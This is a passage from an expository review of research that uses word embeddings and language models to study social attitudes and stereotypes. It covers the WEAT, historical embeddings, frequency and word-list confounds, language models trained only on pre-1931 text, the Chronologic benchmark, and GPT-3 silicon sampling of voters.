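Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to these vectors. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 2017. Instead of timing people as they sort words, their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares cosines. It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as words about careers and families. Each target word *w* gets the score

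*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

The table shows an invented example, in which vectors have only two numbers, "office" is (1, 0) and "home" is (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | Cosine with "office" | Cosine with "home" | *s* |
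|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Paul | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Amy | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The men's names average 0.44 and the women's −0.44. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so *d* is 0.88/0.50, or about 1.76. Like the score of the Word Association Test for chatbots, *d* measures how consistent an association is, not how strong. If John and Paul both scored 0.01 and Amy and Lisa both scored −0.01, *d* would reach its maximum of 2.

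To check that a result isn't due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues repeatedly split the target words into two sets at random and count how often the gap between them is larger than the gap between the original sets.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) applied the Word Embedding Association Test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. People who took the corresponding Implicit Association Test had an effect size of 0.72. The two effect sizes can't be compared directly, because the first describes variation between words and the second describes variation between people. The vectors also reproduced harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and one that many people would call prejudice, European American names being more pleasant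 than African American ones.

Caliskan and colleagues then compared the vectors with official records. For 50 occupations, they calculated how much closer each word was to female words than to male ones. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job, as reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. So the same measurement can reflect a prejudice in one case and an accurate fact about employment in another, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

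### A century of gender and ethnic stereotypes

If text from 2015 reflects who works as a nurse in 2015, text from 1910 might reflect the society of 1910. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tested this with word vectors in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. For the present, they used vectors trained on Google News. For each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, they used vectors that other researchers had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They also trained their own vectors on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005.

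They scored each occupation by its distance from two average vectors, one for words about women and one for words about men. They used common surnames to represent ethnic groups. They then compared the scores with census records and old surveys of stereotypes. They report *r*², the square of the correlation, which is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship explains.

| What the text was compared with | *r*² | Correlation |
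|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations in 2015 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Women's share of occupations, weakest decade of the nine | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Hispanic share of occupations in 2010 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations in 2010 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| How male or female people think each occupation is | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| How male or female people thought adjectives were, weaker of two surveys (1977 and 1990) | 0.10 | 0.31 |
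| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people (1933, 1951 and 1969) | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Other writers sometimes confuse the two columns. For example, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review of the method, reports the 0.50 in the first row as a correlation, which makes the match look weaker than it was.

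The comparison with stereotypes is the most informative. People's ideas about occupations fit the text better than employment figures did. Garg and colleagues also found that occupations people thought of as more female than employment figures would predict tended to be more closely associated with women in the text (the correlation was 0.81). So the text seems to reflect what people believe about nurses and engineers more than who holds those jobs. That makes it useful for studying attitudes, but researchers should be wary of using it to reconstruct employment in a decade with poor records.

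In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men than to words for women. In a preprint of the paper, Garg and colleagues (2017) reported almost no such gap, so the exact zero point of these scores probably depends on the details of the analysis.

The evidence on change over time is mixed. The average occupation became more closely associated with women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women took paid work. But the comparison has only nine decades, and many things rose steadily over that period. Two other results are harder to explain by a shared trend. Associations between adjectives and gender changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other consecutive decades. And the stereotypes of Chinese people that became more common among Princeton students also tended to become stronger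 in books. This result has an *r*² of 0.47, but its *p*-value of 0.014 implies that it is based on only about a dozen stereotypes.

Individual words can be vivid examples but are less reliable evidence. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but not among the closest 100 in 1990. However, Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words, because "hysterical" is still closer to women than "emotional" is in the Google News vectors.

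Events can also change an association. In the *New York Times*, words about Islam moved closer to words about terrorism after the World Trade Center attacks of 1993 and 2001. As with negative regard, factual reporting alone could explain this change.

### Which beliefs about people text gets right

Gender and occupation are an easy case because some jobs are overwhelmingly male or female and everyone knows which. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, tested a much wider range of beliefs. They asked 247 Americans to rate 57 kinds of people, such as judges, toddlers, bullies and Republicans, and about 15 people rated each kind. The ratings covered 17 dimensions, including good or bad, powerful or powerless, age, gender, race, and how strongly each kind of person brought to mind institutions such as medicine or the family.

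They then tried to recover the average ratings from 12 publicly available sets of vectors, using several word lists and formulas. The average correlation was 0.32 across all these combinations and three older surveys. Results varied little with the formula but a lot with the dimension being rated, with text matching the survey well on institutions and gender and poorly on race.

The match was best on the dimensions where the 57 kinds of people differed most, with a correlation of 0.91 between that spread and the accuracy of the text. The result for race may therefore depend on who was on the list, since few of the 57 have a strong racial association. Joseph and Morgan suggest that a list of heavily racialised identities might have reversed the positions of race and gender.

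Next they tested individual beliefs. For the belief about how old boys are, for example, they compared boys with every other kind of person the survey rated as clearly older or younger, and counted how often the vectors gave the same order. On average, the vectors ranked 74.9% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the three older surveys, the figure was between 71% and 82%. Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and much lower for those near the middle of a scale. On the scale for how likely someone is to be Black, the vectors placed "thug" and "criminal" exactly where the survey did, but not "liberal".

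This pattern arises partly because someone at the end of a scale is further from most other people than someone in the middle is, so random errors are less likely to reverse their ranking. Suppose that people are spread evenly along a 100-point scale and that the text's estimate of the difference between any two of them has a random error with a standard deviation of 40 points. The vectors would correctly rank someone at the end against 84% of the others and someone in the middle against only 72%, even though they measure both equally well. This doesn't fully explain the near-perfect accuracy at the extremes.

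Joseph and Morgan conclude that text captures extreme and widely shared beliefs well but is unreliable for neutral or disputed ones. Their evidence is stronger for extreme beliefs than for widely shared ones, because distance from the middle of the scale was the only factor that predicted accuracy in all four surveys. They include agreement partly because people who rate something at the very end of a scale must largely agree with each other.

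Even so, the method works best for beliefs that hardly need checking, such as that thugs are bad, and worst for those on which evidence would be most useful. A standard embedding also gives each word only one vector. If half of all writers described bankers as honest and half described them as crooks, the vector for "banker" might end up midway between good and bad, as it would if nobody had an opinion about them. A survey would show the disagreement. A score near zero can therefore mean indifference, disagreement or a measurement error.

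Joseph and Morgan suggest that researchers may be safest studying only the most extreme results. This advice is of limited help because their finding is about beliefs that are extreme in the survey. A researcher who has only the text must rely on scores that are extreme in the text, and some of those will be extreme because of errors.

The 74.9% is also a best case, because it uses the combination of vectors, word list and formula that agreed best with the survey for each dimension. Nine of the 12 sets of vectors produced the best match for at least one dimension, so a historian studying 1910, with no survey from that time to check against, would not know which set to trust.

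### Word frequency

The most serious technical objection is that an embedding also encodes how common a word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by randomly shuffling the words in the English Wikipedia. Shuffling destroys every real association but leaves each word as frequent as before, so a sound measure should find no bias. Both word2vec and GloVe still placed common words closer to words for men. This is probably because "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" only 3.5 million times, so common words are closer in frequency to "he".

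van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, describe a case in which frequency produced a convincing but false result. They trained vectors on 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and used the WEAT to measure whether each area's tweets associated Black first names with unpleasant words. The scores correlated with residents' average results on the Implicit Association Test at 0.23, and the link held up after the usual adjustments for poverty, education, population and region.

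However, areas with higher scores had less racial resentment in surveys, which should already have raised doubts. When the researchers adjusted for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, none of the five relationships they tested remained statistically significant. Writers use positive words more often than negative ones, so rare words tend to end up near negative words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, and the test registered their rarity as hostility. With only 214 areas, the study can't rule out a small real relationship, but it shows that a measure can agree with an outside survey for the wrong reason.

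Frequency might also explain part of a result that *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* credits to Kurdi and others. They found that groups portrayed as warm in text are also portrayed as competent, contrary to a leading theory of stereotypes. If common words end up closer to positive words in an embedding, a group that writers mention often will look both warm and competent. But they also found the same pattern in implicit tests on people, which word frequencies in a corpus can't directly explain.

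One remedy is to count words directly. For a word *x*, a set of female words *A* and a set of male words *B*, Valentini and colleagues use

bias = log (*P*(*x* | *A*) / *P*(*x* | *B*))

where *P*(*x* | *A*) is the probability that a word found near a female word is *x*. If "engineer" makes up 1 in 10,000 of the words near female words and 2 in 10,000 of those near male ones, the bias is log(1/2), or −0.69. The greater number of male words cancels out because each probability is calculated separately. In the shuffled text, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

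However, counting misses indirect associations. If writers call women "caring" and nurses "compassionate", an embedding can link women with nurses, but a count of words that appear together can't. Counts are also noisy for rare words. Researchers who prefer embeddings can adjust for word frequency, as van Loon and colleagues recommend, or repeat their test on shuffled text to see how much of the effect remains.

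### Word lists and names

Researchers also have to choose lists of words to stand for women, unpleasantness or an ethnic group. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers, seven of which reused lists from earlier research. Some lists contained stereotypes, such as "mom" in a list for domestic work and "fat" in a list for ugliness. A list of unpleasant words included "jail" and "poverty". If newspapers often report that Black Americans are poorer or more likely to be in prison, a test with that list could count those reports as evidence of dislike.

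Antoniak and Mimno compared six lists of words for women by measuring how close each list was to unpleasant words in book reviews. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography. One list consisted of words like "she" and "her", while another included "nun", "heroine" and "actress", which refer to women who do different things in a history book.

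The choice of word list doesn't always matter this much. Garg and colleagues report similar results with other lists, and Joseph and Morgan found that the choice had a limited effect on most dimensions. The exception was gender, where replacing words like "he" and "she" with the words on the survey's own rating scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the analysis with several lists and reporting all the results.

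Lists of names are particularly difficult to use. Black and white Americans share so many surnames that Garg and colleagues had to leave Black Americans out of their study. Antoniak and Mimno found published lists of Black and white surnames that both included Harris and Robinson, and comparing those lists would reveal almost nothing about race. First names separate the groups better, but distinctive ones are rarer, which brings back the problem of frequency. Names may also refer to people outside the group being studied. The 20 surnames that Garg and colleagues used for Asians were mostly Chinese, and many of the people called Wong in an American book from 1910 may have lived in China, so the results may reflect American views of China as well as of Asian Americans.

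### Other languages, newer models and new surveys

*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applies the WEAT to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and Common Crawl text in 75, and reports stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The researchers translated English word lists that American psychologists had chosen for American participants, and the words may fit some languages better than others. Languages of rich countries also tend to have more text online, which makes their word vectors more precise and might make any association look more consistent.

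Even where text ranks occupations well by gender, it badly misrepresents how common they are. According to *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), farm work and unskilled labour make up 40.2% of the world's jobs but only 1.7% of occupation mentions in a large body of text. Professionals make up 52.2% of the mentions. This is an example of reporting bias. Some of the gap probably arises because most of the world's farm workers live in countries that produce relatively little of the text.

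Large language models allow a more direct comparison because researchers can ask them to rate words. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares ratings of 766 words by 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on ten dimensions of meaning. Larger models resembled people more closely, though not equally on every dimension, and size explained about 16% of the variation in similarity. The 100 data points in that analysis come from pairing each model with each person, so the finding about size depends on only five models. The words are also general vocabulary, so the study tests how well models capture word meanings, not what people believe about each other. The models may also have memorised published ratings.

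Researchers can also compare models with a better survey, published by Boutyline and Johnston in 2025, in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal activity and answers with these ratings. The survey reuses the words and 20 scales of a 1958 survey and adds scales such as "free–unfree" and "equal–unequal", so researchers could check vectors trained on 1950s books and on recent text against people's ratings from both periods. This would test whether changes in text follow changes in what people think.

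## Models trained only on the writing of the past

Word vectors can show which adjectives appeared near Asian surnames in the books of 1910, but they can't answer questions. A student who wonders what Victorians thought about divorce may instead ask a chatbot to reply as a Victorian, but the chatbot's training text also contains later writing, including more than a century of opinions about the Victorians.

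Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs* (2025), compare a model trained on modern text to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who can't forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, because it is built into the model's parameters. The model also learns later norms, which are harder to notice than later facts. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on only historical text, but this is expensive and old text is scarce, so it makes sense to check first whether a cheaper method is good enough.

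### Telling GPT-4o that it is 1913

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested two cheaper methods. In the first, they gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. For comparison, they trained a small model, GPT-1914, on books from 1880 to 1914, using about $1,440 of computing time. A separate program, trained on dated American texts, then estimated when each continuation was written.

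Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their estimated dates and those of the real passages was 0.310, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. Showing the model 20 examples instead of one didn't help (0.350). GPT-1914's divergence was 0.006, although its text was less coherent.

The second method was fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. After training on about 2,000 passages from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, slightly better than GPT-1914. But a program that estimates dates probably relies on coarse features of style, so the researchers also recruited human experts. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now see differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. Others described places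 outside Europe and generalised about race. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on four fifths of the pairs at a time, so they could test it on the rest.

Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task difficult and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). They had to decide, for example, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" They didn't rate any real passages, so it's unclear how far 80% falls short of what authentic text would score.

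A second group therefore saw the real passage and three model answers side by side, without labels, and had to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. When readers chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they chose the real passage 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

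Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026), who study how language changes, similarly found in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that their models trained from scratch on period text kept historical periods apart better than fine-tuned ones did.

### How the present leaks into talkie-1930

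Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the best-known historical model, talkie-1930, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The corpus stops at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are now in the public domain in the United States.

Some later text got in anyway, because library records sometimes give the wrong date for a document and a reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. The team built a filter to discard documents containing word sequences that don't fit the period, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version still produces some details about the Second World War, the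 United Nations and the division of Germany.

Scanning errors are another problem, because all the text comes from paper and conventional scanning software garbles a lot of it. In one sample of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4". In the team's experiments, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models reads old print more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription, which can make the leakage worse. Levine and colleagues are developing their own scanning system to avoid this.

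Post-training also introduces modern influence. The team first made example questions and answers from the period's etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. Then they used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to produce the kind that Claude rated highly. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

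Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. Readers can easily spot a modern format, but they would have no such clue if the judge also preferred tolerant or balanced answers and so made talkie's opinions milder than those in its corpus. An auditor who wants to know what attitudes the old text contains should therefore start with the base model.

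The team also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin does better on standard knowledge tests, though removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The pair is more useful for an audit than talkie alone, because comparing the two base models' answers about working mothers, for example, could show what the older text contributes.

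A cut-off date also doesn't place a model in a particular year. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When asked who was president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover and sometimes James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. Breen, who tested talkie before its release, suggests that the etiquette manuals gave the chatbot a Victorian manner, although the base model has plenty of information on the 1920s. Without a date in the prompt, talkie's answer about marriage could reflect any decade in a century when the law and customs of marriage changed a great deal.

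### Ranke-4B and a model from 1913

Two other teams have tried to keep modern influence out of post-training as well.

| | talkie-1930 | Ranke-4B | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 4 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Corpus | 260 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Cut-off | End of 1930 | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 1913 |
| Post-training | Period reference books, then ratings by Claude and chats with it | Texts from before the cut-off | Answers built from words in period passages, questions mostly from the model itself |

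Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich developed Ranke-4B, and a daily.dev summary of the project lists its sizes and dates. SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich* describes the team's aim in post-training as "uncontaminated bootstrapping", which means disturbing the value judgments from pretraining as little as possible. Ranke-4B is distinctive for its series of cut-offs, so a researcher could ask the 1929 and 1933 versions the same questions about banks or unemployment and see whether the answers changed after four more years of text.

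*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the corpus consists of books from Harvard's libraries. The team removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, which reveal a later date.

Their post-training follows an unusually strict rule that each example answer may use only words from a particular period passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "thou". A program discards any answer that breaks the rule. Claude wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained their own base model to write questions the same way, which gave them 287,860 more examples. The vocabulary rule keeps modern words out of the answers, but a current language model still chose which examples were good enough to keep. If it tended to reject offensive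 passages, the finished model would be more polite than its sources.

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by asking several historical models about 1,744 events since 1700. They counted an answer as correct if it gave accurate information that wasn't already in the question. Talkie answered correctly for 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it. Two versions of TypewriterLM did so for about 20% before the cut-off and 0.3% or 0.6% after it. These leaks amount to about nine events for talkie and between three and seven for each version of TypewriterLM, too few to rank the models. TypewriterLM also recalls less overall, so it would leak fewer events even if its corpus contained as much modern text as talkie's.

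The researchers traced one of the leaks to the way library catalogues date series. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because its corpus included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue listed every volume under 1882, the year the series began, so they all passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

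Luo and colleagues point out that their test could miss social values that leaked in from later writing, which is a serious gap for anyone studying attitudes. A question about the Civil Rights Act has an obvious date, but a sentence from a 1950s manual about how fathers should treat their sons may give no sign of when it was written.

### Chronologic's two ways of scoring

A model with no leaks from later periods can still represent its own period badly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), released in September, tests for this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks, novels, and books published in Bombay and Peking. Of these, 359 ask for a missing phrase or sentence, 273 ask for a passage or a line of dialogue, and 234 test knowledge and reasoning.

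Each question specifies whose perspective the answer should take. For example, one asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, from the perspective of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who wrote a history of the subject in 1922. Basu's answer is that Indians had introduced Western education themselves before Macaulay wrote about it. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report for the colonial government, which credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so period style alone is not enough to choose between them.

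In the first scoring method, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the real answer and to each of three to seven wrong ones, without having it write anything. To compare answers of different lengths, they average log *p* per token, as pretraining does. The model gets the question right if the real answer has the highest average. This method works only for models whose probabilities are available, which excludes most commercial ones. The table shows the percentage of right answers for three of the base models.

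| Model | Missing text | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie leads because it learned its probabilities from text of the period. The comparison with its twin makes this explanation convincing, since the two models differ only in their training text. Qwen is more than five times talkie's size, yet it does worse than guessing on the first two kinds of question. Guessing would give between 12.5% and 25% on a question with one real answer. The probability of a long answer depends largely on its style, and a model trained on the web assigns a higher probability to modern phrasing than to the phrasing of the real answer.

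The second scoring method lets the model write its own answer. For the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks whether that answer is at least as good as the real one. For the harder ones, including all the requests for passages and dialogue, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model's answer with the real answer and with each wrong one, each time choosing the one that better fits the context. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns these choices into a strength for each answer. If two answers have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

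In one question, an American army engineer in 1861 considers whether new rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones in coastal forts. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This answer got 16 points out of 100. Its strength was −1.65, compared with 1.34 for the best wrong answer, so it would beat that answer only about 5% of the time. The low rating probably reflects hindsight, because an engineer in 1861 couldn't be so sure that rifled guns would win.

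The table gives the scores for free writing. The last column shows how many years too late the style appears to be, according to a program that estimates dates.

| Model | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and reasoning | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
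| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

The commercial models are far ahead here, partly because Talkie follows complicated instructions poorly. Its post-trained version ranked the real answer first on 37% of the missing-text questions when scored by probability, but earned only 6 points when it had to write the text itself. Newer commercial models can also reason before they answer, and they are good at spotting bad imitations. The reasoning models in the study picked the real answer over a poor one of their own 71% to 84% of the time.

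These results supersede part of the 2025 study. Telling GPT-4o the date and the kind of writer did little to improve its style, but the same information is enough to bring GPT-6 Astra within about four years of the target date.

On passages and dialogue, the best model still scores only about 72, compared with 90 for authentic text. Underwood and colleagues set the average authentic answer to 90 so that the scale would resemble the one for the simpler questions. They say that it would otherwise have scored between 33 and 65, so the ratio of 72 to 90 doesn't mean that the best model is 80% as good as a period writer. A check with six human readers gives a better idea of the size of the gap. For every 10 points between two models, readers were about 5 percentage points more likely than chance to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. If the same rule holds for authentic text, readers would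 prefer it to the best model's answer about 59% of the time.

Much of the score of 72 also has little to do with the writer's perspective. When the researchers paired the questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer, GPT-5.4's score for passages and dialogue fell from 68 to 54. The drop shows that the model uses the description, but it can evidently earn more than half the points with the wrong one.

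### The score that matters for attitudes

Free writing shows that a model can produce one suitable answer. That may be enough for a classroom chatbot, but researchers studying a period's attitudes need to know how common each view was. Suppose 70% of the writers in 1880 who mentioned wives taking paid work disapproved of it and 30% approved. A convincing paragraph on either side would score well without revealing the split. Asking a commercial chatbot many times may not reveal it either, because post-trained models tend to repeat the same opinion.

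Underwood and colleagues argue that probability is the score that matters for this kind of research. They suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how its probability changes when the prompt specifies a different decade, country or genre. A well-fitted base model could show, for example, whether novels treated some behaviour as normal while conduct books still condemned it. A researcher would still have to try many wordings of each view, since a sentence can be improbable just because its words are rare.

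Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that no model is ready for this yet. Talkie's 24.9% on passages is hardly better than guessing. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answers, so lower is better. It ranges only from 0.157 for talkie to 0.163 for the worst of the seven models. If the score averages the squared errors over the options, a model that gave each of five options the same probability would score 0.160. The size of talkie's probabilities therefore carries little information, even when the model ranks the right answer first.

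Underwood and colleagues observe that commercial models also exaggerate whatever separates the past from present norms when they imitate historical writing. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. Durmus and colleagues saw similar exaggeration when they asked a model to answer as a Russian. Anyone who used a commercial model's imitations of the past to measure how much attitudes to women have changed since 1880 would probably overestimate the change.

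### Past minds or surviving books

The idea that historical models could stand in for the people of the past comes from *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024), an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The article proposes running psychology experiments on "faux individuals", whose answers "can reflect the psychology of past societies" (quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*).

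Varnum explained the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Psychologists who study the dead have to rely on indirect signs, such as divorce records or the words in books. Models trained on modern text have reproduced the results of many experiments on living people, and the models' answers resemble those of the Western populations that wrote most of the text. Models trained on Roman or medieval Persian text might therefore answer like Romans or medieval Persians. Varnum wants to test, for example, whether differences between men's and women's preferences in partners go back hundreds or thousands of years.

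In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives, not the beliefs of a population. Those archives depend on who could write, in which genres, and what later generations kept. Poibeau distinguishes three levels of claim. A textual claim might be that novels of the 1850s often describe servants as dishonest. A discursive claim might be that writers could call servants dishonest without having to defend it. A population-level claim would be that most people in the 1850s distrusted servants, and it needs evidence from outside the text, since many of those people were servants themselves.

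Breen is more hopeful about the models but equally doubtful that they can reveal what anyone privately thought. Asking one to explain Lincoln's depression would produce historical fiction. Breen would instead use them to explore a period's "mental furniture", the assumptions and authorities that its writers took for granted, and then go back to the sources. This mental furniture is close to what an auditor means by normalised views. A claim about it is a claim about writers, so it avoids most of Poibeau's objection.

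Varnum concedes that surviving text over-represents educated elites. Models trained on it reflect this bias. When Breen asked talkie 70 times about its profession, age and home, it usually described a man, often in London, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or gentleman. In TypewriterLM's corpus, records of London's central criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence, make up 0.07% of the text. Chronologic doesn't correct for this bias, because its right answers also come mostly from published writing, so researchers could learn little about people who never published anything even from a model with a perfect score.

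Varnum suggests two partial remedies. One is to adjust the models or weight their answers using what psychologists know about social class today. This assumes that class shaped people's minds in 1850 as it does now, which is one of the things researchers would have to find out. Weighting also can't help if a group left no text. The other, more promising remedy is to compare the models' answers with independent historical evidence.

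Offensive answers alone don't show whether a model is accurate. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report whose headline calls talkie exclusionary, racist and sexist, covers an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious methodological and historical distortions in the model. Racist output is to be expected from a model trained on a great deal of writing from before 1931, and its absence would be more suspicious. It is harder to tell whether the model expresses such views as often as writers of the period did, or as often as the public held them.

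American pollsters began to survey national samples in the 1930s, which gives researchers a chance to test whose opinions these models have learned. Ranke-4B has versions whose training text ends in 1939 and 1946, and if that text includes enough American writing, researchers could compare the models' answers with those polls. They could also give the 1933 version the survey of ethnic stereotypes that Princeton students, a highly elite group, answered that year. If the models matched the students but not the national polls, this would suggest that they had learned the opinions of the people who wrote and bought books.

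## Simulated respondents and the gap between writing and attitudes

Researchers usually check a model's account of living people by comparing those people's survey answers with the answers of simulated respondents, which are models answering as people of a given description. If the answers matched, researchers could try out a questionnaire in an afternoon for a few dollars, or estimate opinion among people who seldom respond to pollsters.

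### Giving GPT-3 the background of a voter

Some groups write far more of the web than others, which skews a model's unprompted opinions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed a correction that they call silicon sampling. If *B* is a person's background and *V* a vote, the share of people who vote a certain way is

*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) *P*(*B*)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. A representative survey supplies *P*(*B*), the share of people with each background. The model only has to supply *P*(*V* | *B*), which is how people with that background vote.

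The researchers took the backgrounds from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person text with details such as race, sex, age, ideology and party. They ended it with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded GPT-3's probability for each candidate's name. GPT-3 gave Donald Trump an average probability of 43.2%, while 47.7% of the participants had voted for him. The candidate GPT-3 rated likelier matched the participant's own vote in 87% of cases. For 2020 the figure was 89%, although GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election.

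This test is easier than it looks because the text given to GPT-3 already includes the person's party. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans' votes in all three elections studied, but only 53% to 62% of votes by independents who lean towards neither party, where tossing a coin would match about half. Argyle and colleagues correctly point out that these independents are hard for anyone to predict, but they are also the voters a pollster most needs help with.

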